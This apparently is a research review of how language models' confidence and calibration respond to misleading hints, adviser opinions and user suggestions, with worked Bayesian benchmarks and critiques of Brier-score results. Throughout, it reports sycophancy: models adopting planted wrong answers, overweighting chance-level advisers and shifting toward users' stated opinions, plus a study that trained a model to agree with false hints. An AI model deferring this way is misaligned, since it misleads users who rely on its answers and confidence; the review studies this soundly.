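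The team measured confidence as the token probability of each option after calibration. They divided the logits by 3.3 before converting them into probabilities, because this value gave the lowest ECE on Gemma's first answers. For example, an option whose logit is 6.6 higher than the other's has a probability of 0.999 before calibration and 0.88 after. The ECE after calibration was 0.09 and the AUROC was 0.88. The team then tracked confidence in the first answer, even when the model switched to the other one.

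Gemma changed its answer in 32.5% of cases when its first answer was hidden and in 13.1% when it was visible. Most of these changes followed opposing advice, which changed 85.0% of hidden answers and 39.2% of visible ones. With the first answer hidden and no advice, Gemma still changed about 12% of its answers, so some switching was random variation between attempts.

The table shows the average difference between Gemma's final confidence in its first answer and the confidence that Bayes' rule would give. Negative values mean Gemma was less confident than it should have been.

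| Advice | First answer hidden | First answer shown |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.001 | 0.210 |
| Agreeing | 0.051 | 0.090 |
| Opposing | −0.300 | 0.086 |

The value of 0.001 shows that the second turn alone did not distort the confidence measure. When the first answer was hidden, opposing advice moved confidence 2.58 times as far as the benchmark on average, and agreeing advice moved it 1.095 times as far. At a ratio of 2.58, confidence in A in the worked example would fall from 0.75 to 0.27 instead of 0.56, and the model would wrongly switch to B.

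However, the ratio cannot be the same for every adviser. It is undefined when the stated accuracy is 50%, because the predicted change is zero. It can't exceed 1 when the stated accuracy is 100%, because the predicted confidence in the first answer is already zero.

The switching points are easier to interpret. Kumaran and colleagues estimated the initial confidence at which Gemma switched half the time when its first answer was hidden and the advice opposed that answer. At that point, the advice leaves the model at even odds, so the initial confidence equals the adviser accuracy implied by the model's switching.

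| Stated accuracy of the adviser | Confidence at which Gemma switched half the time | Bayesian switching point |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.77 | 0.50 |
| 60% | 0.92 | 0.60 |
| 70% | 0.96 | 0.70 |

Gemma gave more weight to advisers with higher stated accuracy, but it gave every adviser far too much. It treated an adviser with 50% accuracy as if it were right 77% of the time, even though the prompt said that 50% was random chance. The prompt also said that the adviser had learned from exactly the same dataset. If that means the adviser and Gemma share errors, an adviser less accurate than Gemma should have had even less influence than the benchmark allows.

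GPT-4o also overweighted opposing advice. The team couldn't test this in o1-preview because OpenAI does not expose its logits. DeepSeek 7B did not follow the advice at all. A statistical model of Gemma's confidence, fitted to the SimpleQA results, also predicted Gemma's behaviour on arithmetic well, so the pattern was not specific to latitudes.

Kumaran and colleagues argue that sycophancy alone does not explain these results, because they would expect it to make a model give too much weight to agreeing and opposing advice alike. They suggest that training on human preferences may make models too deferential to other parties in general. The advice came from another model, so any deference was not directly to the user's opinion.

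### Preference for an answer already given

The same experiment also showed a bias in the opposite direction. When Gemma could see its first answer, its confidence in that answer was 0.21 above the benchmark even with no advice. In research on people, this is called choice-supportive bias. The model produced its first answer from the same question and knowledge, so seeing that answer gives it no new evidence.

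The bias raised confidence, which largely offset the overweighting of opposing advice. Confidence after opposing advice was 0.086 above the benchmark when the first answer was visible and 0.300 below it when the answer was hidden. After the researchers subtracted the boost from seeing the answer, opposing advice still moved confidence 2.0 times as far as it should have. GPT-4o and o1-preview also kept their answers more often when they could see them.

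Kumaran and colleagues tested three explanations for the bias. One was that the model simply copies the visible answer, so they asked it which of two numbers was even and displayed the wrong number as its first answer. It rejected the displayed answer 74.5% of the time, compared with 8.8% when the displayed answer was its own, so it was not just copying. Another was that text in the prompt outweighs knowledge from training, so they invented cities and listed their latitudes in the prompt, which put all the information there. The bias remained. The model changed 17.2% of its answers when they were visible and 33.2% when they were hidden.

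The bias disappeared when the prompt attributed the first answer to a different model of similar size. Gemma then changed 33.2% of visible answers and 31.3% of hidden ones. This is the reverse of what Bayes' rule implies, because another model's answer can contain independent information, whereas Gemma's own earlier answer contained none but still had a large effect.

A model's confidence can also change during a conversation in which nobody offers advice. Harshavardhan (2026), in *Self-Anchoring Calibration Drift in Large Language Models*, asked three models questions and followed each with four requests to elaborate, such as "Can you explain your reasoning step by step?" From the first turn to the fifth, stated confidence changed by an average of −0.032 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, +0.007 for GPT-5.2 and +0.001 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Only Claude's change was statistically significant, and it came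 almost entirely from open-ended questions. On factual questions, confidence was already close to 100% and did not drift on average.

Explaining an answer may give a model good reasons to revise its confidence. But a rational answerer can't expect to revise it in a particular direction on average, because if it expects to be less sure after explaining, it should be less sure already. So a consistent shift in a model's average confidence would be an error, though any single change may be justified.

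The evidence for such a drift is weak. Each model answered only 15 questions in the conversation condition, five from each subject area. One follow-up asked what the model was "most and least confident about", which could itself have lowered Claude's confidence by prompting it to look for doubts. The calibration results are also hard to believe. When Gemini answered the same questions five times in separate conversations, its ECE fell from 0.327 to 0.005 by the last attempt. The model could not have learned anything from one conversation to the next, yet Harshavardhan calls the drop natural improvement.

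### Why even a dog's opinion moves a model

An adviser at chance should have no effect on questions with any number of options. In *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026) tested this on four-option questions from MMLU, a set of exam-style questions on many subjects. If an adviser is right with probability $r$ and otherwise picks one of the three wrong answers at random, the log-odds of the suggested answer should shift by

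$$\Delta = \log\left(\frac{3r}{1-r}\right)$$

This is zero when $r$ is 25% and negative below that, because a source that is wrong more often than chance is evidence against the answer it names.

The researchers tested three small reasoning models: Qwen 3.5 2B, Gemma 4 E2B and SmolLM3 3B. The hint was "A professor thinks the answer is (X). What do you think?" Other prompts replaced the professor with "my friend" or "my dog". They sampled 200 to 500 answers per question and condition to estimate how the hint changed the probability of each answer.

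The shifts had roughly the form that Bayes' rule predicts. On average, the suggested answer gained about the same log-odds whether its initial probability was 10% or 90%, and the other three options kept roughly the same proportions among themselves. This supports part of the premise behind induced consistency, that a hint multiplies the odds by a similar factor across questions. But the effect varied widely between individual questions, and when the friend had a large effect on a question, the dog usually did too.

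The size of the shifts depended little on the adviser's reliability. The professor had more influence than the friend or the dog, whose effects were almost equal. In Qwen and Gemma, the dog's opinion raised the log-odds by at least 2, which multiplies the odds by more than seven. A shift of 2 would be right for an adviser who is correct 71% of the time.

Guo and colleagues then stated the source's accuracy, using nine values from 0% to 100%. Qwen and Gemma moved towards the suggested answer even when the stated accuracy was 25% or lower. Raising the stated accuracy from 5% to 95% should have increased the shift in log-odds by 5.89, multiplying the odds by 361. The actual increase was 1.46 for Qwen (a factor of 4.3) and 0.40 for Gemma (a factor of 1.5).

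A rational answerer might doubt the stated accuracy, which would account for some of this. Suppose it averaged the stated accuracy with 70%, because people seldom quote useless advisers. It would then treat a source described as 25% accurate as 47.5% accurate and move towards the source's answer. Its shift would grow by only 2.06 as the stated accuracy rose from 5% to 95%. To match Gemma's increase of 0.40, it would have to ignore the stated accuracy almost completely.

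The models could move away from an answer when the prompt rejected it directly. When a professor said that the answer was "not (X)", the log-odds of X fell by 3.1 in Qwen and 1.5 in Gemma. But the models apparently did not treat a very unreliable source's suggestion as evidence against the suggested answer. Even when the source was "a malicious actor trying to mislead you", the log-odds of that answer rose by about 0.44 in both models.

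One possible cause is training that rewards a model for following hints. The usual objective for such training balances the reward $R$ against a penalty, with weight $\beta$, for departing from the original model. At its optimum, training adds $R/\beta$ to the log-odds of the hinted answer, whoever gives the hint. Guo and colleagues tried this on a small artificial model with $R = 1$ and $\beta = 0.6$, which would add 1.67. After training, the model moved towards suggestions from a source that supplied no information. Its answers without hints also changed, which altered the final size of the effect. The experiment shows that such training could produce the pattern, but the team lacked the training records needed to check whether it did so in Qwen or Gemma.

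These three models are very small, and larger ones may adjust better to an adviser's reliability. Gemma 3 12B responded more to stated accuracy in the two-turn experiment, although the tasks also differed. In both experiments, however, advisers described as no better than chance still influenced the model, and a model that accepts that description should give them no weight.

### Separating evidence from the wish to agree

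A user's opinion could move a model because it is informative or because the model tends to agree with users. Atwell and colleagues tried to separate these effects by asking models the same question with no opinion, with an opinion from a named third party, and with the same opinion from the user ("I believe"). The models gave percentage probabilities for how conversations would end, whether actions were moral, and whether behaviour was acceptable in a given culture.

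If both opinions are equally informative, any extra shift toward the user's opinion is a sign of sycophancy. The table shows the average change in log-odds when the model gave a single estimate.

| Model | From no opinion to a third party's | From a third party's opinion to the user's |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.2 1B | −0.042 | 1.163 |
| LLaMA 3.2 3B | −0.079 | 0.624 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.264 | 0.351 |
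| Phi-4 14B | 0.183 | 0.201 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.323 | 0.075 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.083 | 0.069 |

All six models shifted significantly more when the opinion was attributed to the user than to a third party, but the size of the difference varied greatly. For GPT-4o mini, a third party's opinion would raise a probability of 60% to about 67%, and attributing it to the user would add less than two percentage points. The two LLaMA models hardly responded to a third party's opinion, so nearly all of their shift came from attributing it to the user.

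This comparison is better than counting every shift as sycophancy, but the third party is an imperfect control. The third party is a stranger with a randomly chosen first name, and the opinion of a user who has read the conversation may deserve more weight. The control may also include some sycophancy because, as Atwell and colleagues point out, a user who mentions only one outside opinion may seem to share it.

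Their other measure asks whether the model's probabilities are consistent with one another. Besides the prior probability of an outcome $X$, the model estimates how likely a piece of evidence $E$ would be if $X$ were true and if it were false. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that the model ought to state after seeing the evidence:

$$P^*(X \mid E) = \frac{P(E \mid X)\,P(X)}{P(E \mid X)\,P(X) + P(E \mid \neg X)\,(1 - P(X))}$$

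With a prior of 0.5 and likelihoods of 0.6 and 0.3, Bayes' rule gives a posterior of 0.67. If the model's estimate rises from 0.75 to 0.80 after the user gives an opinion, its error grows from 0.08 to 0.13. If the estimate instead rises from 0.55 to 0.65, the error shrinks, even though the estimate moved twice as far. In the results, the user's opinion increased the error when a model had overreacted to the evidence and usually reduced it when the model had underreacted. The increase partly follows by definition, because the analysis selected cases in which the estimate was already too high and then rose further.

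However, this formula does not include the user's opinion. The evidence $E$ is a separate fact, such as the country where the behaviour took place, so the benchmark gives the opinion no weight. It can show that the opinion moved the model away from what the evidence implied, but not how much a well-informed user should have moved it. The models' errors were already large before the user gave an opinion. The typical (root mean square) gap was between 0.197 and 0.454 with single estimates, and adding the opinion changed it by at most 0.059 overall.

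The shifts in *BASIL* are not directly comparable with those in the two-turn experiment, which used token probabilities. Kumaran (2026) concludes in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* that token probabilities follow the evidence for an answer, while stated confidence mainly reflects how ready the model is to commit to it.

### Hints with no stated reliability

Most hints, such as "I think the answer is C", come with no stated accuracy, so the right shift depends on how often such claims are true where people use the model. Suppose a model gives D 85% and the other three options 5% each, and the hint names C. The table shows what the model's probabilities should be after the hint, assuming wrong hints are spread evenly over the wrong options.

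| Share of such hints that are true | Likelihood ratio for C | Probability of D | Probability of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 27 | 0.37 | 0.59 |
| 60% | 4.5 | 0.72 | 0.19 |
| 25% | 1 | 0.85 | 0.05 |
| 5% | 0.16 | 0.89 | 0.01 |
| 0% | 0 | 0.89 | 0.00 |

If users are right 60% of the time, the model should keep D but lower its confidence to 72%. It should switch to C only if more than 85% of such hints are true. Moving from 85% confidence in D to 85% confidence in C would require hints that are true at least 91% of the time, even if C had started with all of the remaining 15%. A moderate loss of confidence after a misleading hint can therefore be reasonable, but adopting the planted answer with no loss of confidence is usually reasonable only if the source is very reliable.

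The last row describes an experiment in which every hint is false. A rational answerer who knew this would rule out C and become slightly more confident in D. But if developers trained a model on such tests alone, it could learn to reject what users say, which would make it less accurate wherever users are usually right. A fair test needs true and false hints in proportions similar to those in actual use.

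The kind of mistake users make also matters. If C is a common misconception and 80% of the users who get the question wrong choose it, the likelihood ratio falls from 4.5 to 1.9. Users are right as often as before, but their choice of C is less informative because many of them would choose it even if it were wrong.

A rational answerer would still need more than a single reliability figure for each source. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, estimated how reliable a source must be before showing its answer improves a model's accuracy, and found that this depended on how well the model did on its own. On questions that the models alone got right only about 10% of the time, eight of nine benefited even from a source that always gave a near miss. On questions that they usually got right, the same near misses lowered accuracy. No rule that considered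 only the source was best for any of the nine models.

If an adviser answers many questions, a system can estimate its reliability from those it has already checked. *BaRe-Mem* (2026) does this for a model that can consult other models. It expects an accuracy of $\rho$ when trustworthy advice is available and $\kappa - \delta$ when it is not, where $\kappa$ is the model's accuracy alone and $\delta$ is the harm from bad advice. With $T$ as the highest reliability estimate among the advisers, the expected accuracy after consulting them is

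$$A(T) = T\rho + (1-T)(\kappa - \delta)$$

If $\kappa$ is 0.75, $\rho$ is 0.90 and $\delta$ is 0.10, the model should consult them only when $T$ is above 0.4. This method needs a record of verified answers, which a model doesn't have for a stranger who sends a single message.

### What should "Wikipedia claims" be worth?

A hint that cites Wikipedia raises two separate questions: whether Wikipedia is right, and whether it makes the claim at all. The person writing the prompt may have misremembered the article or invented the citation. If $g$ is the share of such citations that are genuine, $w$ is Wikipedia's accuracy on questions of this kind and $u$ is the accuracy of the false citations, the share of these hints that are true is

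$$r = gw + (1-g)u$$

Suppose Wikipedia is right 95% of the time and an invented citation names one of the four options at random, so $u$ is 25%.

| Citations that are genuine | Hints that are true | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 95% | 57 |
| 80% | 81% | 12.8 |
| 30% | 46% | 2.6 |
| 0% | 25% | 1 |

If one citation in five is invented, the hint's likelihood ratio falls by more than three quarters. Improving the encyclopedia until $w$ reaches 100% would raise the ratio in the second row only to 17. If people invent citations mainly to support wrong answers, $u$ is below 25% and the ratio is even lower.

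The answer a hint names is also evidence about whether its citation is genuine. Suppose the model again gives D 85% and C 5%, and 80% of citations are genuine. A genuine citation would name C only about 6% of the time, while an invented one would name it 25% of the time. Once the hint names C, the probability that the citation is genuine falls from 80% to about 50%. The model should then give D 53% and C 40%, keeping its answer but with much less confidence. If it remembers the Wikipedia article from training, it has even more reason to suspect the citation.

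In Xiong and colleagues' experiments with planted wrong answers, the phrase "Wikipedia claims that the answer is" gave no evidence for the answer it named. In ordinary use, the strength of that evidence depends on $g$, which developers would have to estimate by checking citations in real conversations.

Guo and colleagues also placed the professor's and the dog's hints inside a mock retrieved document, with a title and document tags. Qwen and Gemma still moved substantially towards the suggested answer. A warning not to trust the document reduced the shift by about 1 to 2 log-odds units but left it well above zero. A model that can search Wikipedia would do better to open the article and use what it finds as evidence than to guess how much to trust the quotation.

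## Do misleading hints make calibration scores worse?

In experiments by Sicilia and colleagues, misleading hints made models less accurate but mostly did not make their calibration scores worse. When every suggestion from the user was false, the models' accuracy at forecasting how conversations would end fell by 21 to 45 percentage points, but the Brier score of their confidence (its mean squared distance from correctness) improved by 0.07 to 0.10. In question answering, accuracy fell by 7 to 20 points and the Brier score hardly changed.

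Both results are possible because the Brier score depends partly on how varied the outcomes are. If a model is wrong nearly every time, it can score well by giving every answer low confidence, even though this doesn't help identify the few right answers.

### How the team scored confidence

Sicilia and colleagues started from a raw signal $Z$, which was either a rating from 1 to 10 that the model wrote or the token probability of its answer. They then used Platt scaling, a standard method for turning a raw signal into a probability of being correct, $\hat{P}$:

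$$\log\left(\frac{\hat{P}}{1-\hat{P}}\right) = \alpha Z + \beta$$

The researcher chooses $\alpha$ and $\beta$ to fit answers whose correctness is already known. If the signal doesn't predict correctness, $\alpha$ will be near zero, and every answer will get a confidence roughly equal to the average accuracy of the answers used for fitting.

To measure the effect of a suggestion, the team defined Brier Score Bias as the average Brier score on clean prompts minus the average on hinted ones:

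$$\text{BS Bias} = \mathbb{E}[\mathrm{BS}_{\text{clean}}] - \mathbb{E}[\mathrm{BS}_{\text{hinted}}]$$

A positive value means that the score improved after the suggestion. They also used the Brier Skill Score, which compares the confidence $\hat{P}_i$ with a forecast that always states the average accuracy $\mu$. With $y_i$ equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one,

$$\mathrm{BSS} = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (\hat{P}_i - y_i)^2}{\sum_i (\mu - y_i)^2}$$

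A perfect forecast has a skill score of 1, and one that always states the average has a score of 0. A negative score means the forecast is worse than always stating the average.

### How accuracy can fall while the Brier score improves

Suppose a model is right on 60% of clean prompts and 20% of hinted ones, and its raw signal carries no information. Platt scaling then gives every answer the same confidence, and that value depends on which answers were used to fit the scaling. For each skill score below, $\mu$ is the accuracy in the same row.

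| Answers scored | Answers used for fitting | Accuracy | Confidence | ECE | Brier | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Clean | 60% | 0.60 | 0 | 0.24 | 0 |
| Hinted | Hinted | 20% | 0.20 | 0 | 0.16 | 0 |
| Clean | Both | 60% | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.28 | −0.17 |
| Hinted | Both | 20% | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.20 | −0.25 |
| Hinted | Clean | 20% | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.32 | −1.00 |

AUROC is 0.5 in every row because the confidence never separates right answers from wrong ones. The Brier score improves by 0.08 whether the researcher fits the scaling separately for each kind of prompt or once for both. It gets worse only when the researcher fits the scaling on clean prompts and does not refit it.

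*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes a three-way split of the Brier score that explains this. If all answers in a bin have the same confidence, then

$$\mathrm{Brier} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}(\mathrm{conf}_b-\mathrm{acc}_b)^2 - \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}(\mathrm{acc}_b-\mu)^2 + \mu(1-\mu)$$

The first term is the calibration error. The second improves the score when confidence separates more accurate groups of answers from less accurate ones. The third depends only on accuracy. It is largest at 50% and shrinks towards zero as accuracy approaches 0% or 100%. A hint that lowers accuracy from 60% to 20% therefore reduces this term from 0.24 to 0.16, even if the model's confidence estimates are no better.

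### Does this account for the published results?

Sicilia and colleagues refitted the scaling for each share of correct suggestions, apparently using clean and hinted answers together, so their scaling already reflected how often hinted answers were wrong. To test whether the change in accuracy could explain their results, we can calculate what would happen if every answer received the same confidence.

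The average accuracy of the four forecasting models was 56.4% on clean prompts and 20.3% after false suggestions. With equal numbers of clean and hinted prompts, the shared confidence would be about 0.38, giving Brier scores of 0.278 on clean prompts and 0.194 on hinted ones. The published scores range from 0.274 to 0.286 on clean prompts and from 0.186 to 0.209 on hinted ones, depending on the signal. The table repeats the calculation for the other shares of correct suggestions. The table's accuracy figures come from the ordinary prompt, but the stated ratings required a slightly different one.

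| Suggestions that were correct | Accuracy after suggestion | BS Bias, token probability | BS Bias, stated rating | BS Bias, same confidence for all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20.3% | 0.099 | 0.076 | 0.084 |
| 25% | 36.8% | 0.024 | 0.015 | 0.013 |
| 75% | 70.0% | 0.037 | 0.022 | 0.036 |
| 100% | 86.3% | 0.134 | 0.123 | 0.128 |

A signal with no information would thus produce nearly the same improvements. The calculation also explains why the published Brier score for question answering changed by only 0.0005, even though the suggestions lowered average accuracy from 57.5% to 43.1%. These accuracies are on opposite sides of 50%, where $\mu(1-\mu)$ peaks, and almost equally far from it, so $\mu(1-\mu)$ is about 0.245 for both.

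Sicilia and colleagues give much the same explanation in their appendix. They argue that when users are more consistently right or wrong, sycophantic models are too, which reduces the variance in correctness and so lowers the Brier score. They found the smallest improvement when the suggestions were closest to being right half the time, as this account predicts. But they also say that the raw signals must have remained a robust guide to correctness, because otherwise the Brier score might have risen. The calculation shows that this condition is unnecessary.

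Their skill scores also give little support to it. When the forecasting data covered all types of suggestion, token probability with ordinary Platt scaling had a skill score between −0.006 and 0.014. In question answering, the skill score fell from 0.065 when all suggestions were false to 0.020 when all were true, while Brier Score Bias rose from almost zero to 0.102. Confidence therefore explained less of the variation in correctness when all suggestions were true, even though the Brier score improved most in that condition.

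*PARROT* (2025), a later benchmark of sycophancy, attributes the improvement to models relying on the human to know the answer. This explanation isn't needed either, because a change in accuracy is enough to account for the numbers.

Sicilia and colleagues conclude that seeing a model's confidence could help users notice sycophantic errors. To test this, they asked the six graduate students who read Qwen2's explanations to also rate how likely each one was to change their minds, on a five-point scale. Without the model's confidence, explanations written after a false suggestion scored 0.39 higher than those written without one. With the confidence shown, they scored 0.21 lower. The reversal fits their conclusion, but neither difference was statistically significant.

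### When nobody refits the score

A deployed application normally can't refit its confidence to each kind of hint. It uses either a scaling fitted on earlier questions or the raw confidence. If the forecasting models' confidence had been fixed at their clean accuracy of 56.4%, their Brier score after false suggestions would have worsened from 0.246 to 0.292, although the same fall in accuracy improved the published score.

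Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured confidence without such a correction in *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep*. They asked three small open models questions, replied to each answer with a randomly chosen persuasive message, and compared ECE (the average gap between confidence and accuracy) before and after the message. The table gives the results for LLaMA 3.1 8B.

| Question set | Token probability, before | Token probability, after | Stated confidence, before | Stated confidence, after |
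|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.064 | 0.264 | 0.220 | 0.417 |
| SciQ | 0.073 | 0.216 | 0.151 | 0.321 |
| Natural Questions | 0.241 | 0.350 | 0.417 | 0.511 |

ECE based on token probability rose for all three models on all three question sets. ECE based on stated confidence rose in eight of the nine cases. The exception was Gemma 2 9B on Natural Questions, where it fell from an already high 0.481 to 0.474.

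LLaMA also became more confident in some of its new mistakes. On average, it had changed a right answer to a wrong one in 23.7% of the conversations where its confidence increased. The experiment differs from that of Sicilia and colleagues in its models, its questions and its use of a second turn, so it doesn't isolate the effect of refitting. But its results are in the direction that the calculation predicts for an uncorrected score.

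### Users who say how sure they are

Sicilia and colleagues also measured how the Brier score changes when the user adds "I am about 20% sure" or "80% sure" to the suggestion. For some comparisons they made the simulated users calibrated, so that suggestions marked 20% or 80% were correct that often. The other users were right half the time, whatever confidence they stated. The table shows Brier Score Bias in forecasting, where positive values are improvements.

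| User's claim | Suggestions that were correct | Stated rating | Token probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% sure | 50% | −0.001 | 0.001 |
| 80% sure | 50% | 0.004 | 0.001 |
| 20% sure | 20% | −0.007 | −0.015 |
| 80% sure | 80% | 0.010 | 0.009 |

The user's claimed certainty made almost no difference to the Brier score unless it matched how often the user was right. When it did, the score was slightly better with confident users and slightly worse with hesitant ones. Sicilia and colleagues see this as a drawback of hedging, since a user who admits doubt gets a less reliable confidence score.

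The pooled fit can explain this result too. Here the scaling covered equal numbers of prompts with no suggestion, a plain suggestion, a hedged one and a confident one. If true suggestions help equally whatever certainty the user claims, accuracy should be about 34% after the calibrated users' hedged suggestions, 73% after their confident ones and 54% overall. Giving every answer a confidence equal to that overall accuracy would produce Brier scores of 0.265 after hedged suggestions and 0.233 after confident ones. Subtracting these from the clean-prompt score of 0.246 gives predicted changes of −0.019 and 0.013, close to the measured ones.

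Hedged suggestions worsen the score because accuracy after them is far below the average and the scaling doesn't account for the hedging. Confident suggestions move accuracy almost as far above the average, but the fall in $\mu(1-\mu)$ more than offsets the error. Sicilia and colleagues responded with SyRoUP, a method that gives the scaling step the type of suggestion as an extra input.

### Wrong options beside the right one

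Multiple-choice options put several wrong answers into the prompt without claiming that any of them is true. *Mind the Confidence Gap* (Chhikara, 2025) had nine models answer short factual questions freely and then choose from four options, three of them plausible wrong answers written by GPT-4o mini. The idea came from psychology, where asking people to consider alternatives can reduce overconfidence.

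On the difficult SimpleQA questions, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 35.1% to 73.4% and its ECE fell from 0.450 to 0.037. Across the nine models and three question sets, ECE fell in 25 of 27 cases. The exceptions were GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo on the much easier TriviaQA, where GPT-4o's ECE rose from 0.071 to 0.083 even though its accuracy rose from 89.7% to 95.6%.

These results don't show that the wrong options made the models more cautious. The options also included the right answer, and the prompt said so, which meant that guessing would be right a quarter of the time. If GPT-4o was overconfident throughout the SimpleQA test, its average confidence was about 0.80 without the options and between 0.70 and 0.77 with them. The calibration error would then have disappeared mainly because accuracy rose to about the same level as confidence.

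Chhikara suggests that the options inflated confidence on easy questions, but this can't fully explain the rise in GPT-4o's ECE. Overconfidence can't contribute more to ECE than the model's error rate, which was 0.044 with the options. The rest of the 0.083 must have come from answers that were right more often than the model's confidence implied.

The options also caused new errors. On SimpleQA, GPT-4o switched to a wrong answer on 137 of the roughly 1,520 questions it had answered correctly without them (9%), and LLaMA 3 8B did so on 62 of about 207 (30%). Chhikara reports these losses as shares of all changed answers, 8.0% and 4.4%, which makes the smaller model look harder to mislead. A better ECE or higher overall accuracy would not reveal these new errors.

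### Warnings that information may be missing

A cue can also make an answer seem less certain without proposing another one. In *When Confidence Fails*, Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026) added warnings of increasing strength to 500 medical exam questions without changing the questions themselves. The warnings ranged from a note that some clinical details might be incomplete to an instruction to answer cautiously if uncertain.

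Besides ECE, the team measured the unsafe confident error rate, which is the share of all questions that a model answers wrongly with a confidence of at least 0.8. The table shows the results without a warning and with the strongest warning.

| Model | Accuracy | Stated confidence | ECE | Unsafe confident errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 82.8% → 83.6% | 0.809 → 0.798 | 0.040 → 0.048 | 3.4% → 2.8% |
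| GPT-4o | 78.4% → 80.4% | 0.909 → 0.895 | 0.119 → 0.079 | 18.0% → 13.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 70.6% → 68.2% | 0.901 → 0.860 | 0.193 → 0.176 | 24.8% → 16.2% |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 75.0% → 75.0% | 0.908 → 0.895 | 0.171 → 0.148 | 22.2% → 21.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 49.8% → 49.6% | 0.987 → 0.971 | 0.489 → 0.473 | 49.8% → 49.2% |

In this test, accuracy barely moved and unsafe errors fell for all five models, although Tahermazandarani and colleagues say in their abstract that accuracy falls as uncertainty increases and that unsafe errors rise substantially. Confidence dropped only slightly, which the researchers treat as a failure to respond to uncertainty. A large drop would have helped Mistral, which was right only half the time and almost always highly confident, but it would have made GPT-5 badly underconfident, since GPT-5 was still right more than 80% of the time.

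A second test replaced the correct option with one saying there was insufficient information. GPT-4o chose this option 38.2% of the time and GPT-5 19.2%. But GPT-5 was less confident in its wrong choices, so its unsafe confident error rate was 18.6%, compared with GPT-4o's 42.8%. GPT-5 still had the worse ECE, at 0.600 compared with 0.486, even though a hospital that sent every answer with confidence below 0.8 to a doctor would catch far more of GPT-5's errors than of GPT-4o's.

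Details about the patient can also change confidence. *Calibrated?* (2026) added irrelevant mentions of sexual orientation and religion to medical questions. The AUROC of OpenBioLLM-70B, a medical model, fell by up to 3.7 percentage points. GPT-5.1's AUROC rose, by 3.7 points in one condition.

### Training a model to agree

Rewarding a model for accepting misleading hints during training might also affect its calibration. In *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*, Sahoo (2026) trained Qwen3-8B with a reward of 1 for agreeing with a planted wrong answer and −1 for contradicting it. Hedging earned 0.2, and words that express certainty earned up to 0.5 more. A control model received ordinary training on correct TriviaQA answers.

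Sahoo then tested the models on 1,000 exam questions without hints, using the token probability of the chosen option as confidence. ECE was 0.097 for the original model, 0.099 for the control model and 0.103 for the model trained to be sycophantic. The 0.006 increase from the original model to the sycophantic one was not statistically significant (p = 0.38). Accuracy fell from 55.6% to 54.9%.

The "collapse" in the title therefore did not occur. After confidence was rescaled using 200 separate questions, the sycophantic model had a lower ECE than the original, 0.042 compared with 0.060. Sahoo suggests that the training was too weak, since the original model had corrected the planted answer in two of three sample prompts and seemed to resist the reward. The test would also miss damage that appears only when a prompt contains a false claim, because a model could become far more likely to accept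 a user's suggestion while its confidence on clean questions stayed much the same.

### Testing confidence under changes of wording

In *Calibration Is Not Enough*, Xia and colleagues argue that calibration scores should be combined with tests of how confidence responds to changes in language. They define three such tests, none of which requires knowing the right answer.

Robustness measures whether the confidence in an answer stays the same when the prompt changes its wording but not its meaning. The score is 1 minus the standard deviation of the confidence across prompts, averaged over questions. Stability applies the same formula to differently worded answers with the same meaning. Sensitivity measures whether answers with different meanings get different confidence. For each question, the team sorts repeated answers by meaning and takes the largest group $G$ and the smallest group $S$.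 If $\Delta$ is the average absolute difference in confidence between answers from two groups, the sensitivity for that question is

$$\lambda = \left|\Delta(G,S)-\Delta(G,G)\right|$$

Xia and colleagues tested five ways of estimating confidence on nine models. P(True), in which the model judges whether a given answer is true, had the best AUROC but was not very robust. Platt scaling was among the top two methods on both Brier score and AUROC, but it was worse than random numbers at distinguishing between different answers. Stated confidence was the least robust. In one example, GPT-4o's stated confidence in a single answer ranged from 0.05 to 0.95 across seven ways of asking for it.

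The team did not test misleading hints, and its measures need some adjustment for them. A model should not always be perfectly robust to a hint, because a claim from a reliable source should change its confidence. Sensitivity also ignores whether the right or wrong answer gets the higher confidence. Suppose a model gives the right answer, D, confidences of 0.85 and 0.83 on two attempts, and gives the wrong answer, C, 0.40. The sensitivity is 0.43. If the model instead gives D 0.45 and 0.43 and C 0.88, the sensitivity is still 0.43, although the model is now more confident in the wrong answer. A study of hints would have to check whether confidence moved towards the right answer or the planted one.

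The framework also leaves out consistency-based confidence because its measures already require several answers per question. We therefore can't tell from it whether agreement between answers is more robust than stated confidence to changes in wording.

### Which scores belong together

Most developers publish no calibration scores. In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) found none in the public reports for nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They propose printing a calibration score beside every accuracy result. That would clearly improve ordinary benchmarks, but a study of misleading hints needs more than this one added score.

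Interpreting calibration scores first requires knowing the accuracy on clean and hinted prompts and the adoption rate. *PROOF* (2026) found that 18 models lost between 9.2% and 79.4% of their right answers under adversarial wordings, but strictly adopted the false hint in 0.04% to 27.5% of eligible cases. In the other errors, the models gave answers that the hint had not named.

The study should then give average confidence, ECE and the Brier score for each kind of prompt, with any scaling fitted on clean prompts and left unchanged. Results from a refitted scaling should go in a separate column, because they show how well one could predict errors after seeing many hinted examples. The Brier Skill Score should use the accuracy on the hinted prompts as its baseline, so that a model's score doesn't improve just because it is wrong more consistently.

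Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider AUROC less useful for deployment because it depends only on how answers rank by confidence, not on the confidence values themselves. With hints, the same property makes it essential, since a general fall in accuracy doesn't by itself change the ranking. Researchers should calculate it on the hinted answers alone. If they mix in clean ones, a confidence score that only reflects whether a hint is present would appear to separate right answers from wrong ones. The share of wrong answers above a fixed confidence threshold also shows how many errors would go unchecked, which is what a user most needs to know.

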